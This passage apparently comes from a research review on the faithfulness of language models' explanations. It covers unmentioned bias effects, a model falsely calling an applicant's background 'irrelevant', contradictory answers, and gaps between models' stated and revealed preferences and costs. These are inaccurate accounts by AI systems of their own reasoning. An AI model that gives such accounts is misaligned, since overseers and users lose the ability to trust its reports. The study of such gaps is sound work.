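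The search found no unmentioned effect for most combinations of concept and model. In 83% of those combinations, the researchers had dropped the concept because the model cited it. In the other 17%, the model didn't cite the concept and the concept had no significant effect. So the models mention most of the concepts that o3 proposed, including some with large effects. In one test, living near the job raised a candidate's acceptance rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in every flipped pair. In a hiring test, good English raised the rate by 21.5 points, and the model cited that in 79% of responses. The unmentioned effects are small partly because the search excludes concepts that the models mention.

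The 83% is not a rate of accurate reporting. The researchers dropped 47% at the fourth step, before they had tested whether the concept had any effect, so the models may have cited concepts that made no difference. They dropped the other 36% because the model cited the concept in the flipped pairs, but it only had to do so in just over 30% of flips, so it could have left the concept out of most of them.

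The search also counts a concept as cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentions applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models do, sometimes wrote in loan decisions that they were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the applicant's background did affect the decision, that statement was a false denial, but the search would still count the background as a factor the model had disclosed.

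Reasoning models credited planted cues much more often than ordinary models did, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found no such advantage on the loan task. They compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base. Each model had three unmentioned effects and cited about 97% of the significant concepts. This is one pair of models on one task, but it suggests that reasoning models' greater openness about a professor's opinion doesn't extend to an applicant's ethnicity.

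### Scoring every concept in a question

A search for omissions misses false credit, so Matton and colleagues measure both at once. A language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions that change or remove each one. The tested model then answers every version 50 times, which deals with much of the noise. Each concept gets two numbers:

- its *causal effect*, which is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence
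- its *explanation-implied effect*, which is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

The divergence is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of answers move apart. In the nursing example, swapping the genders moved the answers from 26% A and 74% B to 70% A and 30% B:

**causal effect = 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) = 0.42**

The explanation-implied effect of gender was 0. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between their actual effects and their explanation-implied effects. The score is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their actual effects, and negative if they tend to cite the least influential concepts most. Because each question has few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

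| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

The brackets give 90% credible intervals, which are wide because each column is based on only 30 questions. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, is the most faithful.

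One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, explaining that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the details about wealth, the question was at least as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. The wealth details had a causal effect of 0.64 and made the model more cautious, but its explanations never cited them. Matton and colleagues interpret this as a hidden effect of safety training, which teaches models to avoid judging people when a social group is mentioned.

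Claude 3.5 Sonnet made both kinds of error on a medical question about which long-term treatment to give a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the model's answers, at 0.32, but its explanations never cited this. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A model can score high even when its explanations leave out an important factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question because its explanations rightly cited what the men were doing. But wealth also had a sizeable effect of 0.28, and the explanations mentioned it only 2% of the time.

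### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of factual questions to check whether a model's answers contradict each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, correctly reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. The salt flat must therefore be south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In those runs, it tended to argue that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

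The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to each model, asked each question 10 times, and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The model does worse on the question whose correct answer goes against that lean.

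The supposed driver is the lean, which no chain of thought gives as a reason. The table shows results for 11 of the models.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 6.68–8.16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 5.85–7.24% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 3.92–5.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.76–2.60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% |
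| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 0.92–1.55% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |

These figures are shares of all pairs, including the many that a model answered consistently, so they aren't comparable with articulation rates. A model can score near zero because it rarely contradicts itself, so a low score is weak evidence that it would openly report a bias if it had one.

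Ambiguous questions can badly inflate the measure. An earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* gave rates of 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. The rates fell to 0.49% and 0.37% after the researchers filtered out additional ambiguous questions. The remaining flagged pairs are fairly stable. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

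It is less certain that the lean causes the contradictions. Rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and the chain of thought could then accurately report reasoning based on faulty recall. In the typical model, about half of the flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument, which fits that explanation. In about 18%, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues also found that the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, recorded before it began to reason, predicted about two-thirds of the variation in how often it answered "yes" to different types of question. The lean is therefore partly present before the reasoning starts, though this doesn't prove that it produces the answer.

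### Concealment or lack of access

As with planted cues, these methods find omissions but don't show whether a model concealed a factor or had no access to its influence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues say that their search flags both cases. The intervention by Karvonen and Marks helps a little by showing that some models represent race and that the representation affects the decision. But a representation can affect a decision without being available to the process that writes the explanation.

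Grok 4.1 Fast put such an inference into words when it wrote that one university applicant was "likely underrepresented minority based on name". But it is harder for a model to know how a factor affected its decision than to notice the factor, because a model such as Claude sees only one version of a loan application and can't compare it with another. An effect of 3.7 points also means that religion leaves the decision unchanged for most applicants, so "religion made no difference here" would often be true. These studies examined the reasons that models gave for their answers, without then asking whether a particular factor had mattered.

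## Stated preferences compared with preferences inferred from choices

When a model chooses between options that differ in known ways, such as apartments with different rents and sizes, researchers can estimate how heavily it weighs each attribute. They can then ask the model to state those weights and compare its answers with the estimates. This tests whether the model can tell how much a factor influenced its choices, which checking whether an explanation mentions the factor does not.

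### From choices to weights

Suppose a model chooses between two drugs, A and B. Each is low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence (how reliably patients take it), safety and durability. One choice reveals little, because many different priorities could lead a model to pick the safer but less effective drug. Over hundreds of choices between different pairs, most of those priorities would make wrong predictions. A statistical method called logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable:

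**log-odds of choosing A = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄**

Each *d* is A's lead over B on one attribute, counted in steps, and is negative if B is better. Each *w* is that attribute's weight. Suppose the regression gives the weights below, and the model is given a pair in which A is better on efficacy and safety but much worse on adherence.

| Attribute | Weight | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
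| Efficacy | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Durability | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.3, which corresponds to a 79% chance of choosing A. Doubling all four weights would leave the relative importance of the attributes unchanged but raise that chance to 93%. The overall size of the weights therefore depends on how consistently the model chooses, and only their relative sizes show what it favours.

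For attributes with units, such as decibels or square feet, researchers usually divide each difference by the attribute's range, so the weight depends on that range too. Price gets a small weight if all the options cost nearly the same, even if the chooser cares a lot about money.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such weights revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the term to the choices models make in detailed scenarios, as opposed to their survey answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reserves it for choices with consequences, and makes models carry out the tasks they pick. By that stricter standard, all the choices discussed below are stated preferences, because they are hypothetical and never carried out.

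### Scoring a report against the weights

Suppose the model in the drug example reports weights of 60 for efficacy, 20 for adherence, 70 for safety and 10 for durability. Whether this is a good report depends on how researchers score it.

One option is to correlate the reported weights with the inferred ones. Here the correlation is 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. Correlation doesn't depend on units, which is useful because a model can't be expected to report in log-odds. But the correlation would also stay at 0.91 if the model added 50 to every reported weight, and where some weights are negative, that could turn a reported dislike into a liking.

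Researchers can also ask the model which attribute mattered most in a particular choice. For the pair in the table, a model with these reported weights would name safety. That counts as an error because efficacy contributed 1.2 and safety 0.9. Although the difference is only 0.3, the answer gets the same score as naming durability, which contributed nothing.

Researchers can also compare the ratio of two reported weights with the ratio inferred from the model's choices. Here the two ratios are the same, with efficacy three times as important as adherence. Ratios are most useful when a decision trades one kind of harm against another, such as missing a disease against diagnosing a healthy patient, because the ratio of the two harms determines where the decision should switch.

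So the same report can be nearly perfect, wrong or exactly right, and results from studies that use different scores are hard to compare.

### Reporting preferences that training has planted

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 agents to create preferences that a model couldn't report simply by describing what most people like. Each agent had one type of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones.

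The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each agent. The training examples showed which option an agent preferred but never the agent's weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each agent, and a regression on these choices gave the weights the model was actually using.

To get the reports, the researchers showed the model two options and asked "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions", on a scale from −100 to 100. They told it not to state its choice, and averaged ten reports per agent. Every choice and every report had its own context window, so the model couldn't infer its weights from its earlier choices.

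| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred weights and reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Inferred weights and reports, after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences and reports, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
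| Native preferences and reports, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row is a control. Fine-tuning didn't instill the weights perfectly, so the models' choices might still have partly reflected ordinary preferences, which a model could have reported by common sense. If so, the original models' reports should also have matched the inferred weights, but they barely did. The correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 must therefore come from something the models acquired during fine-tuning.

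The correlations are still moderate. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the inferred weights. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because estimating each weight by regression on 50 choices introduces some error, which lowers the correlation.

The researchers then tested whether training could improve the reports. They fine-tuned each model again on one correct report for each of 50 agents and tested it on the other 50 agents. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Each agent's weights were random, so the training examples contained no information about the agents used in the test.

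This training used the planted weights as the correct answers, although the weights a model had learned would have been more accurate. The learned weights probably differed from the planted ones in the direction of common sense, for instance by favoring larger condos. Training on the learned weights might have taught the models to report that tendency, which would have raised the score without improving their knowledge of the planted preferences.

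The last experiment was about preferences that nobody had planted. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new agents, using their own assumptions about what each agent would like. In one case, they chose a cereal for Jean Valjean. Training on reports about planted preferences also improved the models' reports about these unplanted ones, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

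It is less clear what improved. With native preferences, common sense can guide both the choice and the report, so the two may agree without any self-knowledge. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. The prompt doesn't explain that a negative number means "the less, the better", so a model whose choices strongly favored quiet machines might have given noise a weight of +80. The examples of correct reports would have cleared this up, making the reports more accurate without improving self-knowledge.

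The trained models report their weights almost as accurately as the people who chose homes in the study by Morris and colleagues. But those people had no training in reporting their weights, and they were describing their own tastes, while the models were playing characters such as Macbeth.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact about Macbeth's tastes, which the model then output. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly argues that the Plunkett study rules out common sense and inference from earlier outputs as explanations, but not retrieval of a stored self-description.

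### Good choices with bad reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, training five sizes on the same 100 characters. All five learned to choose almost as the planted weights required, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report those weights.

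Even that model's reports became accurate only late in training. In a run with better-tuned settings, the correlation between inferred and planted weights was 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but the correlation between inferred and reported weights was only 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model on reports. Testing only at step 1,000 would have suggested that the model couldn't report its preferences.

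The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so anyone who relied on them would have predicted the choices less accurately than someone who ignored the reports. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for the negative correlation.

The researchers have evidence on why a model's reports can differ from its choices. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 40. When they trained all 40, the model's reports were inaccurate. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, it still learned to choose well, and its reports were much more accurate. Training only the later layers didn't help. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the model's existing machinery for describing things to use it.

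A smaller check on Google's Gemma 4 partly reproduced these results. Among 15 training runs, only runs of the 31-billion-parameter model had both good choices and accurate reports, and every other run with good choices had a report correlation of 0.3 or less. But accurate reports did not lag behind good choices within any single run, so the delay may be specific to Qwen3. Letting the Qwen3 model reason before it answered mostly removed the early dip in accuracy.

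### Naming the attribute that mattered most

In ordinary use, nobody has planted a model's preferences. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four unmodified model families, each with and without extended thinking. The drug example above follows their design. They also used choices between public policies and between software products, again describing each option by four attributes with three levels each. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

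For each type of choice, the researchers fitted the regression to a model's answers on 400 problems and kept another 100 for testing. Because order and labels also affect choices, each problem appeared in four versions, with the attributes in different orders and the options' labels swapped. The model answered each version three times. Each answer was a single line, such as "A. Safety.", giving the model's choice and the attribute it called most important.

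On the test problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. In 61.0% of responses, the model named the attribute with the largest contribution. The models distinguished relevant attributes from irrelevant ones. When the researchers replaced durability with "packaging symmetry" or "label border thickness", the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of responses.

The researchers also asked the same model, in a fresh context, to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute difference was, without telling it which option it had chosen. The highest-scoring attribute matched the regression 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute named alongside the choice, so having just made the choice seems to have given the models no advantage in explaining it.

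### What guessing would score

The 61% should be judged against a higher baseline than the 25% expected from picking one of the four attributes at random. Anyone explaining why they chose drug A would name an attribute on which A is better, and there are often only one or two of those. In the worked example, only efficacy and safety qualify, so someone who knew nothing about the weights would be right half the time.

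The chance level for the whole test can be estimated roughly. If low, medium and high are equally likely, the chosen option is better on one attribute in about 40% of problems, on two in about 45%, and on three in about 15%:

**chance of guessing right = 0.40 × 1 + 0.45 × ½ + 0.15 × ⅓ = 0.68**

Freedman and Toni count an attribute as correct if it contributed most to the option that the regression predicted. In about 20% of responses, the model chose the other option, so an attribute that favors its actual choice can't count as correct. Guessing would therefore score about 54% (0.68 × 0.80) rather than 68%, and a model that knew exactly how it weighs the attributes would score only about 80%. The observed 61% is about a quarter of the way from the guessing score to the perfect-knowledge score.

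The table gives each model's results averaged over the three types of choice, so it doesn't show the large differences between those types. The score in the choice column is roughly the highest a model could reach for naming attributes.

| Model | Choices the regression predicted | Named attribute matched | Rough score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 69.5% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini, thinking | 85.5% | 78.2% | 58% |
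| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 47.8% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano, thinking | 80.2% | 63.5% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 60.3% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 81.5% | 69.0% | 55% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 56.3% | 52% |
| Ministral-3-14B, thinking | 65.3% | 43.6% | 44% |

GPT-5-mini with thinking came close to its ceiling. GPT-5-nano without thinking did worse than guessing, perhaps because it sometimes named an attribute on which its chosen option wasn't better. Thinking improved the reports in three model families. In the fourth, Ministral, the thinking version is a separately trained model whose choices were also much harder to predict. Its low score may therefore reflect a poor estimate of its preferences as much as poor reports.

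Some of the errors arise because two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. Freedman and Toni sorted responses by the margin between the two largest contributions to the option the model had chosen. In the quarter with the smallest margins, the attribute the model named was not the largest contributor 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest margins. Part of this drop occurs because margins tend to be large when the chosen option is better on only one attribute, and a model can then name the right attribute by guessing, without self-knowledge.

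### Cost ratios and the point where a decision switches

An error about weights matters most when it changes the decision someone gets. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill can miss a disease (a false negative) or diagnose a healthy person (a false positive). How sure the doctor needs to be before diagnosing depends on how bad each mistake is.

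Suppose there are only two actions, to diagnose or not. If the patient has the disease with probability *p*, diagnosing is better when the expected cost of a miss is larger than the expected cost of a false alarm:

**p × cost of a false negative > (1 − p) × cost of a false positive**

If a false negative costs *r* times as much as a false positive, the decision switches at:

**p = 1 ÷ (1 + r)**

Suppose a model's choices imply that a false negative is 4 times as bad as a false positive, which puts the boundary for diagnosing disease at 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20. The model reports a ratio of 10, which would put the boundary at 1 ÷ 11 = 0.09. If a patient has a 15% chance of disease, the reported ratio gives a false negative an expected harm of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, compared with 0.85 for a false positive, so the model should diagnose. The ratio implied by its choices reduces the expected harm of a false negative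 to 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, so the model doesn't diagnose. Its choices conflict with its reported ratio for every patient whose chance of disease is between 9% and 20%.

The model's choices switch at 20%, but its written output doesn't describe the switch, which makes this a non-verbalised decision boundary. Reading individual explanations might not reveal it, because a statement that missing the disease would be worse than a false alarm is true at either ratio.

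The actual study had a third action, deferring the decision, which creates a second boundary. If the ratio is 4 and the penalty for deferring is half that for a false positive, it is best to rule out the disease below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. As the penalty for deferring approaches zero, deferring becomes the best action for almost everyone.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning) on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of the condition and, separately, for a decision. They then fitted the penalties for a false negative, a false positive and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities. They also asked each model to state the three penalties, once for the condition in general and once for specific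 patients.

All the models reported a higher ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost than their decisions implied, as in the example. To measure how much this matters, the researchers worked out the best action under each set of costs and counted how often the model had taken it.

| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the specific patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
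|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The general costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were a worse guide to its decisions than choosing among the three actions at random, which would match a third of them. On diabetes, the reported costs matched none of its decisions, while the inferred costs matched 98.6%.

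The comparison favours the inferred costs in two ways. First, judging by their formulas, the researchers score these costs on the same decisions they fitted them to, although fitting only three numbers leaves little room for overfitting. Second, the models deferred almost every time in some settings, so a deferral cost near zero predicts nearly every decision there, even though those decisions contain little information about how the model weighs a false negative against a false positive.

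A more basic problem with the reports is that the model was asked what the relative costs "should be", which invites a recommendation. A doctor can sincerely believe that a missed diagnosis should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still act as if it counted four times as much. Such a gap matters to anyone who relies on the stated policy, but it doesn't show that the model misreported what drove its decisions, because it wasn't asked what drove them. The two prompts also presented deferral differently. In the decision prompt, the model was asked whether it could make a decision, while in the cost prompt, deferring was described as sending the patient for further tests.

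Mismatches can also arise because general priorities differ from judgments about particular cases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, notes that people may represent attributes in general, as covered in a survey, differently from the attributes of a single response they are rating. The patient-specific prompts partly tested this in models. They brought reported costs closer to decisions for Llama and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, made no difference for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and made the match worse for DeepSeek-R1. The level of detail therefore doesn't explain most of the gap.

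### Whether the fitted weights are the right yardstick

All these scores treat a formula fitted to the model's choices as the truth about how it chooses, but the model may work differently. For instance, it might reject any drug with low safety and then choose by efficacy. If it reported this rule accurately, a comparison with additive weights could still mark the report as wrong. The problem is smallest for planted preferences, where the training choices followed an additive formula and the inferred weights closely match the planted ones.

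The additive formula fits the native preferences that Freedman and Toni studied nearly as well as possible. Two runs of the same problem led to the same choice only 73% of the time, so no rule that gives one answer per problem could match more than about 84% of choices. The regression matched 80.4%. Choosing whichever option is better on more attributes matched 63.4%.

They also tried two more flexible formulas. One let a two-step difference count for more or less than twice a one-step difference, and the other estimated a separate choice probability for every combination of differences. The share of named attributes that matched the formula's top attribute stayed between 60.5% and 61.0%. This is weaker evidence against unusual rules than it seems, because the second formula used an additive one wherever a combination had little data, and 400 problems cover the combinations only sparsely.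 The formulas also gave different top attributes in roughly 4 to 7% of cases, so even perfectly accurate reports would score a few percentage points below 100%.

Their occlusion tests are better evidence, because they change the input instead of relying on a formula. The researchers took 314 cases in which the model had named one attribute and the regression pointed to another. They removed each attribute in turn and asked the model to choose again. Removing the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%.

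Where the model's stated preference and the regression disagree, the regression usually identifies the attribute with more influence. But the attribute the model named often influenced its choices too, although some of the changed choices will have been due to chance. In many of the errors in the 61% figure, therefore, the model named a real influence that wasn't the largest. The tests covered only three combinations of model and type of choice, and in all of them the model answered without thinking first.

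Inferring costs from choices also requires assuming that a model acts on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues' main cost ratio estimates changed by at most 2.5% when random noise shifted the probabilities by about 10%, and by less than 2% when five stated probabilities were averaged for each patient. Neither check would reveal a consistent bias. If a model stated 20% whenever it acted on a belief of 10%, the ratio inferred from its choices would be 4 when it was acting on a ratio of 9, and an accurate report of 9 would look exaggerated. Asking for probabilities in a different way changed the typical false-negative ratio by 0.59 for Llama and by 0.12 to 0.20 for the other models.

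The researchers also tested whether the inferred costs could predict how much the models would improve when told to use particular costs. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56, so the inferred costs capture something real about how the models decide. A similar prediction failed when the researchers gave the models accurate probabilities, with a correlation of −0.26. Adding a probability to the prompt changed the models' costs as well as their beliefs. They acted as if deferring had a higher cost, so no single reported cost could match their decisions both with and without the probability.

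## Rules and habits that models learn from examples and are asked to describe

A formula fitted to a model's choices may not capture how the model decides. To reduce this problem, researchers can start from a rule they already know. They teach the model the rule through labelled examples without stating it, check that the model follows it, and then ask the model to describe it.

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built a dataset called ArticulateRules for this purpose. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the results are dated, but the design is still a clear model for such tests. An ordinary input is a string of five lower-case words or digits. Its label is "True" if the string fits a hidden rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and "False" otherwise. The rules come from 29 templates, called *rule functions*,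 which range from "contains a digit" to "words are in reverse alphabetical order". The model is shown dozens of labelled strings and told that the pattern is simple and can be explained in plain English. It must then label a new string or state the rule.

### Finding where the boundary lies

Suppose the hidden rule is "contains the word 'dog'". A model could label every ordinary string correctly while following any of the rules below, because ordinary strings contain no capitals and hardly any longer words that include "dog".

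| Rule the model might follow | "dog" | "DOG" | "dogma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "dog", in lower case only | True | False | False |
| The word "dog", in upper or lower case | True | True | False |
| The lower-case letters "dog", anywhere | True | False | True |

These rules give different labels only on unusual inputs. Sherburn and colleagues use 15 kinds of such inputs, which they call adversarial attacks. Some change a word's case, misspell it, put spaces between its letters or translate it into another language. One replaces the string with an instruction to label it "True". In ArticulateRules, a word in capitals doesn't count as the same word, so the correct label for "DOG" is "False".

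These inputs locate the decision boundary only for the kinds of change they include. Using ten rules, the researchers trained GPT-3 on every attack except one and tested it on the missing one. GPT-3 stayed above 90% accuracy on all ten rules when the missing attack was the embedded instruction, but on only six when it was inserted spaces and three when it was formatting marks around a word.

The scoring also leaves out part of the boundary. The expected explanation is simply "contains the word 'dog'", so a model can get full credit without mentioning that "DOG" doesn't count, even when its labels reflect that distinction. Asking a model directly for the boundary doesn't solve this. Mayne reports in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models can't reliably say how an input would have to change for their decision to flip.

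### Results from GPT-3 to GPT-4

For each model, the researchers picked the three rules on which it labelled ordinary inputs most accurately. They then tested whether it could choose the correct rule from two options and whether it could state the rule in its own words.

| Model | Labels, ordinary inputs | Labels, unusual inputs | Choosing between two rules | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
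| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie (13 billion) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |

The three smallest models' failures mean little, because their labels on unusual inputs show they weren't following the intended rules closely. GPT-3 followed its three rules almost as well as GPT-4 did, but could rarely state them and did no better than chance when choosing between two rules. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since each model had its own three rules and GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions.

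The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled both ordinary and unusual inputs with over 90% accuracy for ten rules. Each problem came with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. When they asked this model to state the rule, it was wrong on all 200 problems. They trained it further on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. Its explanations were correct 40%, 15% and 5% of the time on three rules and never correct on the other seven. It often named the right word but the wrong rule. For example, when the rule was "contains the word 'broke'", it wrote that "broke" was in position 4 and not capitalised.

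### Accurate rules that nobody intended

A model might learn a rule that differs from the intended one but gives the same labels on almost every input. Sherburn and colleagues count an explanation that states such a rule as correct, because they are testing whether the model can describe its own behaviour. They found no such case in the hundreds of explanations they reviewed by hand; each one either matched the expected rule or contradicted the examples.

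Whether a stated rule is scored against the hidden rule or against the model's own labels matters much more in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025). GPT-4 saw objects such as "medium blue rectangle", some of which fitted a hidden rule, and had to state the rule and label new objects. For 34 rules built from "and", "or" and "not", its final statement was equivalent to the hidden rule only 44.1% of the time. When the rule was "circle and blue", for example, GPT-4 stated "large and blue". But 96.3% of its labels fitted the rule it had stated, so scoring its statements only against the hidden rules would greatly understate how well they described its own labelling.

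The 96.3% probably overstates how accurately GPT-4 reports its rules. The researchers asked for the rule before the labels, in the same response, so GPT-4 could have labelled the objects by applying the rule it had just written. Asking for a rule also changed how it labelled later objects. Its accuracy on them was 98.7% when it only had to label them and 93.4% when it also had to state a rule.

Nobody seems to have published ArticulateRules results for the models of 2026, so it is unclear how far they have improved on GPT-4's 72%. The nearest evidence on strong reasoning models is *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). It gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation, and asked for both the rule and the transformed version of a new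 grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude instead proposed finding the numbers that occur least often and returning the second smallest, a rule that fitted every example and gave the right answer.

When the grids were written as numbers, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an incorrect or unintended rule, compared with about 7% of people's. But in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid matched its stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. As with GPT-4, the rule and the answer came in one response, so the match shows that these models can state a rule and follow it. The match is weaker evidence that they can describe what they would have done without stating one.

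*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tests applying a rule separately from stating it. A model labels objects in one prompt and states the rule in another. The researchers tested four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Each object had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high, and the hidden rule used at most four of them. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers had checked that only one rule fit them.

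The models labelled 67 to 83% of new objects correctly. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same objects, only 50 to 63% of the labels were right, compared with 50% for guessing. The models typically listed nearly every attribute as relevant, and none ever named exactly the right set. Accuracy was much higher when the researchers supplied the true rule, so trouble with applying rules doesn't explain the gap.

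In one condition, Qwen2.5-72B labelled 80% of objects correctly, while its stated rules got 50% right. With only two possible labels, the rules must have disagreed with the model's own labels on at least 30% of the objects, so they described its behaviour poorly. With 80% accuracy, the model may have been judging objects by their resemblance to the examples rather than following a clear rule it couldn't state. In that case, no short rule would have described what it did.

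### Procedures learned in training

In all these experiments, the examples were in the prompt, so a model could look back at them while working out what to write. If it learned the rule during training instead, it has to find the rule in what training changed. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test of this on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained each model on four tasks:

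| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Increased Sort | Put four to eight numbers in ascending order |
| Subtracted Table Lookup | Look up the numbers for two Greek letters in one table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour for the result in another table |
| Hot Square Capture | Play an invented game on a 4×4 board, where a piece can capture only from certain "hot" squares |
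| Chess | Give the first move of a puzzle's solution |

The models learned to give only the answer, with no written reasoning. The researchers then asked them to justify their answers and, for every task except chess, to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the true rules, judged the explanations.

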